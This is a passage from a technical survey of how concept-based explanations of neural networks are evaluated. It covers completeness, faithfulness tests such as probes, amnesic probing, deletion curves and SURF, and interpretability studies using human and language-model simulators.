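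One method achieves exact completeness by never throwing anything away. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, let each concept be a subspace spanned by several directions. They cluster activations that lie in a common subspace and use principal component analysis to find the main directions of each cluster. Whatever the concepts fail to span goes into one further subspace, at right angles to all of them. This is the residual. Every list of activations then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept and a part for the residual. If the head is linear with weights w, the score for a class splits in the same way:

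w · z = w · z(1) + … + w · z(n) + w · z(residual)

For every input, the contributions add up to the class score, apart from the constant in the final layer. In Kůr and colleagues' terms, the reconstruction error is zero, so the other errors must be zero too.

For a photograph of a police van, the method found five concepts that seem to show windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings, and tyres. The residual mostly covered the background and was the only part that lowered the score.

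But the guarantee covers the concepts and the residual together, so it would hold for any concepts. In the toy network, an analyst could name only the watermark, put stripes and grass in the residual, and still present a sum that is exactly right for every picture. It is more useful to know how much the named concepts contribute, which Vielhaben and colleagues measure as 1 − |w(residual)|² / |w|², the share of the head's squared weights that lies outside the residual. Stripes alone get 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. In their main experiments, the researchers chose the number of concepts so that this share reached 0.5, which leaves half of the squared weight in the unnamed residual.

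This score uses only the weights, so it does not reflect how the activations vary. If every picture in the toy data had grass, z2 would be constant and stripes alone would determine the output, but the score for stripes would still be 0.8. The score also applies only to a linear head, usually the last layer, although the researchers suggest approximating other heads with linear ones.

MCD uses fewer concepts than principal component analysis but more dimensions in total. To reach a completeness score of 0.5 on ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed 4.8 concepts on average, while principal component analysis needed 147 single directions. Each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, so the 4.8 concepts together used roughly 210. Vielhaben and colleagues acknowledge that one could always reach a given score with fewer concepts by making each one larger, and they inspected the results to check that the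 concepts had not become too broad. Experiments with people would be needed to find out whether they find a 44-dimensional concept simpler than 44 one-dimensional ones. A later variant, HU-MCD, changes the method to make its concepts easier to recognise.

Networks that predict concepts first can also have a residual, called a sidechannel, which designers add when the labelled concepts don't contain enough information for the task. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measured how much such networks depend on it. They replaced the sidechannel's content with something unrelated to the input and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. Networks trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the sidechannel, even though the digits determine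 the sum. When training also penalized this reliance, networks with a flexible head stopped using the sidechannel and remained accurate. Networks with a linear head could not do both, because they needed the sidechannel to combine the digits in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

Debot and Marra tested a network with a linear head on photographs of faces, where the concepts do not suffice to recover the prediction. The network predicted whether a person was young with 84.9% accuracy, and many of its largest weights were on unnamed numbers in the sidechannel. The penalty shifted much of that weight to concepts such as grey hair and reduced the accuracy only to 84.8%. This is encouraging, because it means the sidechannel had been carrying information that the concepts could have supplied. They warn that an earlier completeness score for these networks can be high in such a case, because it measures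 what the concepts could explain, even if the network uses something else.

### Why completeness cannot choose the concepts

The whole layer is always complete, as the last row of the toy table illustrates. An encoder that copies the activations and a decoder that copies them back have no error, but they explain nothing. As with reconstruction error, adding a concept can never worsen the best achievable score. A search for completeness alone will therefore tend towards larger sets, with nothing to stop it before it reaches the whole layer.

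The usual remedy is to ask for completeness from few concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for concept bottleneck models, removes concepts one after another, starting with the most useful, and in a second test restores them in the same order to a network that has none. It counts completeness as stronger when a small fraction of the concepts carries most of the evidence. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compares the formulas researchers use for the properties of explanations, and describes a frequent tension between capturing a model's decisions accurately and keeping the explanation easy to process. On this view, one chooses how much completeness to give up for a shorter list.

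Limiting the size of the concept set is not enough, though. The direction o in the toy table is a single concept with a perfect score under both definitions, but it is just the output under another name. It would explain that the network answered "zebra" because the picture scored highly on zebra. Any network with a linear final layer allows explanations like this. In ResNet-50, the final layer's 1,000 weight vectors recover all 1,000 class scores exactly, apart from the constants, and give fewer numbers than the layer's 2,048 input activations. One vector is enough to explain one class. Because these concepts are both few and complete, ruling them out takes another requirement, most plausibly that people learn something from the concepts beyond the class they already knew.

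Completeness is more useful for rejecting sets of concepts than for choosing them. A completeness of 0.4 means that the network is using something outside the set. Yeh and colleagues suggest that if people cannot make sense of the concepts in a highly complete set, the network may be basing its decisions on properties that are hard to explain at all.

A high score does not establish that the network uses the concepts either. Suppose someone had stamped a watermark on exactly those pictures that contain stripes, so that z3 always equals z1. The watermark would then have an accuracy-based score of 1 and a completeness error of 1, just like stripes, although the head gives it a weight of zero. This happens because the decoder can use the watermark to reconstruct z1, which the head does use. A decoder that could only restore the watermark to z3 would reveal the problem, with a fidelity error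 of 2.24. The freedom to learn any decoder makes the score a fair measure of information, but it is also why scores of this kind do not reliably penalize random concepts, as Kumar and Ahuja (2025) found in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*.

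## Faithfulness: whether the network uses the concepts

A watermark that always appears together with stripes is as complete as the stripes, although the toy network's head does not use it. Completeness measures only the information in a concept, so faithfulness requires separate evidence that the network uses that information. People confuse three claims here. The first is that a probe can read the concept from the layer. The second is that the output is sensitive to the concept, meaning it shifts when the activations move slightly along the concept vector. The third is that the output depends on the concept, meaning it changes when someone adds or removes only the concept.

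The original toy network, where f = 2·z1 + z2 and the three properties are independent, separates the claims:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Slope of f | Change in f when someone adds the property | Does adding or removing it change the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (z1) | 100% | 2 | 4 | always |
| Grass (z2) | 100% | 1 | 2 | never |
| Watermark (z3) | 100% | 0 | 0 | never |

A probe cannot distinguish the three properties. The slope reveals the watermark but also suggests that grass matters, although grass affects only the number f and not the class. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also distinguishes information that a layer merely represents from information that later computations use. It recommends removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computations change as expected.

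### Reading a concept from a layer

A probe can succeed because it is flexible enough to learn the task by itself, with little help from the network. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave probes a second, meaningless task in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. The real task was to read a word's part of speech from the list of activations that ELMo, a language model, computes for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

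A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe's high accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on random labels. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

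*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a layer cannot encode the answers to a random task. If a layer encodes which word it is processing, that information is enough to look up the word's random tag. The paper's own probe scored 74% on the control task, which made it look unselective, but other experiments in the paper suggested that it was selective.

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded and what the network uses, in a vision transformer that counts the objects in a picture. The transformer computes separate activations for each patch of the picture and for one extra summary position, which it uses to produce the answer. The researchers copied activations from a picture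 with two objects into the same place in the activations for a picture with one, and vice versa, to see whether the count changed.

In the final layers, a probe could read the total count with over 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, but copying those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly from the same patches, yet copying a single object's activations could change an answer of 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that the network is still moving information from the patches to the summary position in the middle layers and has finished by the final ones. Their patching experiments cover 20 pairs of pictures and one small network, so they show that the mismatch occurs but not how common it is. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in Qwen3 14B, where relations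 between concepts were often readable but the directions that encoded them had little effect on the model's output.

### Sensitivity to a small step

TCAV's directional derivative does not show whether any larger step would change the answer, as the grass in the toy network illustrates. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) object that sensitivity to a concept does not show that the concept is necessary or sufficient for a prediction.

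The derivative can also mislead if the vector doesn't isolate the intended concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training pictures, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring the bars did not change the network's predictions, which confirmed that it had learned to ignore colour. TCAV still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0, probably because the concept vector had picked up the orientation that went with each colour.

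### Changing the concept in the input

Goyal and colleagues propose to measure what the recolouring measured. The causal concept effect of a concept C on the output f is

CaCE(C, f) = E[ f(x) | do(C = 1) ] − E[ f(x) | do(C = 0) ]

The operator "do" means setting the concept and leaving the others unchanged, rather than selecting inputs that already have it. If watermarks and stripes always coincide in the toy data, f is on average 4 higher for pictures with watermarks than for the rest. But stamping a watermark on a picture does not change f, so the watermark's causal effect is 0.

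A network can use a concept even if the concept's average effect on the output is zero. If the output is the XOR of two coin flips, changing either flip always changes the output, but it raises the output in half the cases and lowers it in the other half, so the average effect of each flip is 0. Measuring the effect on individual inputs avoids this problem.

Making the change is a harder problem. It is easy to recolour a bar, but hard to replace a male doctor in a photograph with a female doctor in the same clothes and pose. Goyal and colleagues train a generative model to draw both versions. That model learns from the same kind of data, though, and may add cars when asked for bicycles, so Goyal and colleagues don't guarantee that the resulting estimates are right. The definition also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude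 each other. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) estimates the same effect by regenerating the input. One advantage of changing the input is that the intervention does not depend on the parameters of the network under study.

### Removing the concept from the activations

Amnesic probing works inside the network, so it needs no generative model. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) train a linear probe for a property and remove from the activations every direction the probe uses. They repeat this with a new probe on what remains until no linear probe does noticeably better than always predicting the most common label. They then pass the remaining activations to the head and measure how much its predictions worsen.

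They applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal, with the words visible in the input. Because removing any directions can harm performance, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
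|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detects phrase starts well (guessing would give 59%), but BERT does not need them at this layer. BERT clearly uses part of speech, because removing it lowers accuracy by 32 points, while the random control lowers it by only 4. Removing grammatical relations reduces accuracy to 7.1%, but this is weaker evidence of use than it seems. The layer has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything, whichever ones they are. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, though six is a very small sample.

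The result for phrase starts also depends on whether the words are hidden from BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about phrase starts lowered BERT's accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.25 points for removing random directions.

The method can also suggest that a network uses a concept when it does not. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can rely on features that merely correlate with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. This happens because standard training favours the widest possible gap between the two groups of examples, and a correlated feature can widen that gap.

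Suppose that watermarks and stripes coincide in the toy network's probe dataset. A probe that maximises the gap weights them equally and returns the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2. Removing this direction replaces z1 with (z1 − z3)/2, which is 0 whenever the two properties agree. The head then computes f = z2, so grass decides the class. On new pictures where the three properties are independent, the class changes in a quarter of cases, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the network used the watermark. In experiments on four datasets, Kumar, Tan and Sharma found that the removal destroyed more of the task's own features as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance.

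In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared reading, sensitivity and removal in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model. Their probe uses the model's activations to predict whether a factual statement is true. They split these activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. Removing features that ranked high in both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. On held-out data the gap was smaller, with 12% flipped for features high in both lists and 8.5% for those high only for the probe, so the probe-only features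 also have some effect on the answers.

Any intervention on activations can also produce the expected output by a route that the network never normally takes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes how this can happen through "hidden pathways", parts of the network that stay inactive on real inputs but become active when someone edits the activations. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network there is no ground truth about which successful interventions succeed for the right reason.

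### Deletion and insertion tests

Papers that propose discovery methods usually test faithfulness by deleting concepts in order of importance. In activation space, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the concept values, rank the concepts by importance, and rebuild the activations.
2. Pass the rebuilt activations to the head and record the accuracy.
3. Set the value of the most important concept to zero, rebuild the activations and record the accuracy again.
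4. Continue down the ranking and plot accuracy against the number of concepts deleted.

An explanation is considered faithful under this test if accuracy falls steeply after the first few deletions. *FACE* summarises the accuracy curve by the area above it. The insertion test starts from a blank representation and restores the concepts in the same order, and a faster recovery in accuracy gives a better score. Both tests depend on the importance scores as well as the concepts, so a bad ranking can make good concepts fail.

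Kumar and Ahuja compared the variants in use and found that nearly every method had its own variant. ACE paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD fills them in with plausible content, and CRAFT sets concept values to zero, as above. Kumar and Ahuja raise two objections that apply to all of them.

Their first objection is that nobody knows how to delete a concept. In the toy layer, −1 means that a picture has no stripes, so setting z1 to 0 does not remove them. If an analyst sets z1 to 0 for every zebra picture, f becomes z2 and half of the pictures remain zebras. If the analyst sets z1 to −1, all of them change class. The test result therefore depends on which value the analyst chooses, even though the network's use of stripes has not changed.

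The other objection is that edited activations may be unlike any real ones. For example, no picture produces z1 = 0. A linear head still responds predictably to such an activation, but a nonlinear head may behave in ways it never does on real pictures. Kumar and Ahuja cite work on heatmap-style explanations in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on an undesirable feature.

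Tests that delete parts of the input can be repaired, but the repairs have drawbacks. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* reviews several. ROAR retrains the network on the edited inputs so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but the test then applies to a different network. ROAD instead fills in the deleted area. Its developers also found that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class.

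Deleting concepts one at a time can miss redundancy as well. If a head outputs "zebra" when it detects either stripes or a mane, deleting only one of them does not change the output when both are present. Canizales and colleagues therefore search for sets of concepts that preserve the prediction when they erase all other concepts, and for sets that change the prediction when erased. They keep only minimal sets, from which no concept can be dropped. For some pictures of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction. They define erasing a concept as removing it without changing the strength of any other concept, but they acknowledge that real erasure procedures can violate this.

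A steep deletion curve can come from concepts that the network uses but that do little to explain why it chose one class over another. *FaCT* (2025) presents a network built so that each class score is exactly a sum of concept contributions. Its accuracy fell sharply after a few deletions, and the concepts responsible were a small set that contributes to every decision.

### Tying the factorisation to the prediction

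Most discovery methods look only at activations and check faithfulness afterwards. *FACE* builds the check into the search. It adds a second term to the reconstruction error of non-negative factorisation and minimises

½ · ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL( p ‖ q )

Here p and q are the class probabilities that the head computes from the original activations A and the rebuilt activations UWᵀ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. λ sets the weight of this term. The head stays fixed, and the optimiser adjusts U and W in turn, replacing any negative entries with zero.

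A small reconstruction error can still change a network's predictions substantially, because the head can magnify it. For a fixed head, Kůr and colleagues' inequality does bound the change, so *FACE* goes too far in arguing that a small error offers no control over predictions, but they found the bound to be loose. On pictures of trains that a ResNet-34 had all classified correctly, accuracy fell to 40% when the head received activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts, and stayed at 100% when they were rebuilt from *FACE*'s.

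On ten ImageNet classes with the same network, *FACE* had the lowest divergence of the three factorisation methods it compared (0.22, against 0.24 for CRAFT and 0.36 for the earlier ICE), but the highest reconstruction error. Its lead in divergence was much larger on the smaller MobileNetV2 (0.22 against 0.40 and 0.47). By a standard inequality, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities add up to at most √(2 · KL). For a divergence of 0.22, this limit is 0.66, so a third of the probability could still be on the wrong classes.

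On the deletion test with the ResNet-34 on ImageNet, *FACE* scored 0.89, CRAFT 0.75 and ICE 0.48. Both objections above apply to these scores. The weight λ also needs tuning for each dataset, because raising it above about 1,000 worsened the deletion and insertion scores on ImageNet but kept improving them on a four-class face dataset.

For the class "gray hair" in that dataset, CRAFT's top concept showed hair and *FACE*'s showed facial features. The paper concludes that the network relies on the face. That may be right, but matching predictions show only that the concepts together preserve the output. To confirm it, someone would have to change the hair colour in the pictures without changing the faces.

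### A linear surrogate: SURF

Kumar and Ahuja (CVPR 2026) propose a test that needs no deletion. Their measure, SURF (surrogate faithfulness), uses a surrogate to compute the output from the explanation alone and compares the result with the network's output. They argue that the surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it stands for the mental calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction. They also argue that it should use everything in the explanation, including the importance scores, and that the comparison should cover all classes.

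For class i, let c_ik(x) be the value of concept k on input x, and α_ik the importance that the explanation gives to it. The surrogate's score for the class is

ŷ_i = α_i1 · c_i1(x) + α_i2 · c_i2(x) + … + α_iK · c_iK(x)

plus the constant from the network's final layer. Nothing in it requires training. SURF then reports two errors, averaged over the test inputs:

- The score error is the average of |y_i − ŷ_i| over all classes, where y_i is the network's score.
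- The probability error is half the sum of |p_i − p̂_i| over all classes, where p and p̂ are the probabilities computed from the two sets of scores. It lies between 0 and 1.

Each error makes up for a weakness of the other. Scores have no fixed scale, and averaging over many classes gives little weight to the class that the network chose. Probabilities have a fixed scale, but the chosen class dominates them.

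Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja constructed three explanations whose ranking by faithfulness is clear. They used a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into 101 classes. The perfect explanation has one concept per class, which is the direction of that class's weight vector in the final layer, and the concept's importance is the vector's length. The second has the same concepts with random importances, and the third has random concepts and random importances. They scored all three with SURF, with the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues, which learns a decoder, and with ICE's measure, which rebuilds the activations without a learned decoder. The table gives the share of photographs for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, with the probability error in brackets.

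| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned decoder | 9.0% (0.865) | 9.0% (0.865) | 97.6% (0.125) |
| ICE's measure | 100% (0) | 100% (0) | 3.3% (0.882) |
| SURF | 100% (0) | 97.5% (0.862) | 1.3% (0.883) |

The learned decoder ranks random concepts far above perfect ones. Neither it nor ICE's measure uses the importances, so they can't detect when those are random. Only SURF ranks the three explanations correctly.

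The 9% reflects a failure of training more than a flaw in the definition of completeness, which requires the best possible decoder. If the 101 weight vectors are linearly independent, as is likely in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, some decoder recovers every score exactly from the perfect explanation, but training did not find it. The test also decodes each class from its own single concept, whereas Yeh and colleagues' decoder received all concepts together. The 97.6% still counts against completeness as a measure. A decoder with a million parameters can apparently learn to recognise the classes from their positions along random directions, so a high score from it is weak evidence that the concepts are good.

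### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. The table includes CDISCO, which finds its directions by singular value decomposition, which is closely related to principal component analysis. ConceptSHAP is Yeh and colleagues' method. Rank correlation measures how closely the surrogate's ranking of all 101 classes matches the network's, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

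| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Score error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |

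ICE's row shows that a surrogate can agree with the network on the top class even when its probabilities are far off. For example, if the network gives a class a probability of 0.95 and the surrogate gives it 0.32 and spreads the rest thinly over the other classes, both choose the same class, but the probability error is 0.63. CRAFT picks the right class nine times out of ten, yet its probability error is about the same as the random explanation's.

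The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other image classifiers, although its probability error on one was 0.567. ICE's agreement on the top class fell to 50% on another. On estimating people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.7 years on average, while the network's estimate differed from the true age by 5.1. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful.

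Adding concepts did not reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, which suggests a natural point to stop adding concepts. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. The other four barely improved or got worse on at least one of the errors. These results are consistent with the rule that an extra concept cannot lower the best achievable completeness, because SURF uses the importances as given rather than finding the best ones. *FACE*, judged by deletion and insertion, improved up to about 25 concepts.

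### What SURF can and cannot settle

SURF applies only to the final layer, where the network itself computes a weighted sum. At earlier layers the head is nonlinear, so a linear surrogate could fail even if the explanation found the right concepts. Kumar and Ahuja leave those layers to future work.

The benchmark also tests most of the methods on a task they were not built for. ICE, CRAFT, MCD, HU-MCD and CDISCO find concepts for a class in pictures of that class, but SURF then uses the zebra concepts, for example, to predict the zebra score of a cucumber. Kumar and Ahuja themselves name this mismatch as a main cause of the errors. The test is defensible, because an explanation of "zebra" that fits a cucumber equally well is incomplete. But someone who only wants to know what distinguishes one zebra picture from another has less reason to worry about a high SURF error.

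The importances are a less obvious source of unfairness. SURF multiplies concept values by them, so they must work as weights. ICE's importances come from TCAV, which gives stripes and grass in the toy network the same score of 1. The surrogate would then compute z1 + z2 instead of 2·z1 + z2 and be off by 1 on every picture, even though the concepts are exactly right. For MCD, Kumar and Ahuja set the importances to the inner products of the class's weights with the concept directions, which are the weights the surrogate needs. Part of MCD's lead over ICE and CRAFT may come from this choice. The scale of the importances cannot fully explain the poor results, because rank correlation ignores an overall scale and is still low for every method.

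Explaining each class by its own score is enough for a perfect result, as it is with completeness. The perfect explanation in the randomisation check does this. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF together with a test of interpretability.

Finally, SURF compares outputs without changing anything, so it cannot distinguish concepts the network uses from concepts that only correlate with them. If the watermark always appears with the stripes in the test pictures, a surrogate that computes 2·z3 has the same error as one that computes 2·z1. Erasing the watermark from a few pictures would reveal the difference, because the network's output would stay the same and the first surrogate's would drop by 4.

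## Interpretability: whether people can recognise and use the concepts

An explanation can match a network's outputs perfectly and still be useless to its reader, for example if it explains each class by that class's own score. Interpretability requires that people can recognise and use the concepts. Researchers test this by checking whether a concept's examples look alike, whether different people give the concept the same meaning, and whether knowing the concept helps someone predict the network's output. Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. For example, people can agree that a concept shows wheels and still be unable to predict the network's output.

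### Whether the examples look alike

The usual test is intruder detection. People see several examples of one concept and one example that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the intruder. Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people sets of six images. The participants found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% of the time for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

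To test CRAFT, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the intruder among five crops, where the intruder came from another concept of the same class. For example, a crop of a chain saw's blade might appear among crops of its engine. The 36 machine-learning experts were right 70% of the time and the 37 laypeople 61%. Fel and colleagues then tested the sub-concepts that CRAFT finds by factorising a concept again at an earlier layer. Accuracy rose to 75% for experts and 67% for laypeople, but only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant. When shown a crop that belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, about three quarters of participants thought it fitted better with the sub-concept's examples. This is weak evidence for the method, since members of a narrower group usually look more alike.

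The result also depends on which examples people see. In the toy network, the entangled concept u is highest for pictures with both stripes and grass. If a test shows only those pictures, u will look coherent, because pictures with just one of the two properties have lower values and are left out. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) addresses this by drawing examples from ten levels of activation and reporting accuracy at each. Its judge is a language model, which reads five passages of text and picks the one that does not activate the concept. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies an intruder test to 141 concepts from a protein model. Of these, 61 beat guessing at the 5% significance level, compared with about seven expected by chance.

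### Whether people agree on the meaning

Ghorbani and colleagues also showed 30 people four segments from one concept and four random segments from the same class, and asked which set was more meaningful. The participants chose the concept 96% of the time, and then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". These answers describe different concepts, because a network that detects faces and one that detects people would respond differently to a photograph of someone from behind.

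Agreement is also of limited use if every concept gets the same name. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* with HU-MCD, their variant of MCD. MCD works on a fixed grid of image locations, which often cuts across objects. HU-MCD instead divides each picture into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects. HU-MCD passes each region through the network with a mask that suppresses the surroundings, then clusters the activations and builds subspaces as MCD does.

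In their study, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted, together with examples of five concepts from the same class. They chose the concept that the region resembled, marked the concepts they recognised, and described those in one or two words. The researchers compared the descriptions using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings.

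| Method | Regions assigned correctly | Concepts recognised | Concepts recognised and given a distinct description | Similarity of descriptions, same concept | Similarity of descriptions, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| ACE | 43% | 46% | 38% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| MCD | 31% | 50% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of MCD's concepts but could barely tell them apart. Descriptions of different concepts were almost as similar as different people's descriptions of the same concept. The absolute accuracies are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded participants who scored below 20%, the level of guessing.

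Segment Anything was trained on outlines that people had drawn or approved, so HU-MCD divides the picture along boundaries like those people draw before the network under study has any influence. Some of the gain in recognisability therefore comes from Segment Anything, and the method could miss a pattern that runs across object boundaries. HU-MCD showed no visible loss of faithfulness on deletion and insertion tests with ten ImageNet classes, where it did better than ACE and at least as well as MCD.

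### Whether people can predict the network

The most demanding test measures simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict the network's output on new inputs. Fel and colleagues used three tasks from an earlier benchmark. Participants studied pictures with the network's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output on new pictures. The utility score is the participants' accuracy divided by that of people who saw the predictions without an explanation, so a score above 1 means the explanation helped.

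| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Types of leaf | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best heatmap method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, with a heatmap for each concept | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the husky task, which uses a biased network, CRAFT raised people's average accuracy from 62% to 94%. On the leaves, which untrained people find hard to classify, it did only slightly better than the best heatmap. The fox task involves complicated failures of the network, and no explanation helped. People were right 52% of the time with CRAFT's concepts, less than half the time with ACE's, and 60% of the time with no explanation.

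ACE had almost perfect results on the intruder test. The experiments used different networks and pictures, so their results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that recognisable concepts can still fail to help, or even mislead. This may be because people assume that the network uses a familiar concept as they would.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Testing many methods this way would take thousands of participants. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, replaced them with a language model, the simulator, which has to predict the outputs of a text classifier. The procedure has three phases:

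1. The simulator reads a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions and, in some conditions, the concepts behind each prediction.
3. It predicts the classifier's output on new texts, without explanations, which could give the answer away.

The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator and the classifier agree. In the main version, the simulator receives each concept as the five words that activate it most, plus the five that activate it least if the concept can take negative values. Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini as the simulator cost about seven dollars.

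Non-negative matrix factorisation ranked first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, and then by single neurons. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings. Across methods, the scores tended to rise with measures of faithfulness and fall with measures of complexity, so simulatability seems to reflect both faithfulness and simplicity. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

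Explanations made no clear difference when the simulator was given the class names, apparently because it classified the texts itself without using the concepts. Poché and colleagues therefore ran a second version with anonymous classes, in which "surgeon" became "Class_0". The explanations clearly helped in this version.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) broadly replicated the ranking but found that neither version reliably tests the explanations. With class names visible, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets without seeing any explanations or examples. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score only 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must reproduce at least 40% of the classifier's errors, which it can presumably do because the same texts confuse both models. Adding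 explanations raised scores only slightly for three of the four simulators.

The score also did not always reflect the quality of the concepts. For the class "dentist", singular value decomposition produced a concept described by words such as "Ph.D." and "Professor", which counted against the class. A sparse autoencoder produced one described by words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on the group of professions that included dentists.

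To test the anonymous version, the researchers invented an empty explanation whose concepts are the class names. For example, it attributes the classifier's choice of Class_0 to the concept "surgeon". This reveals what Class_0 means but not how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it beat every real method. The same empty explanation passes the tests of completeness and SURF, and simulatability was supposed to catch it. The researchers recommend including this baseline in future tests, using more of the classifier's errors, and choosing tasks that simulators can't solve from prior knowledge. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they might also be better at solving the task without them.

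### Automatic measures of readability

Simulatability scores a whole explanation. To sort through thousands of individual concepts, researchers need something cheaper, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, propose measuring coherence. They collect the words x1, …, xn that most strongly activate a concept, including important words from the surrounding text. A language model turns each word into an embedding e(x), and the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

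readability = average over pairs i < j of e(xi) · e(xj) / ( |e(xi)| · |e(xj)| )

A concept in a sparse autoencoder that responds to "north", "west" and "east" scores well, while one that responds to "task", "carbohydrates" and "musician" scores badly. Li and colleagues also apply the same formula to the words the network is most likely to produce when a concept is highly active.

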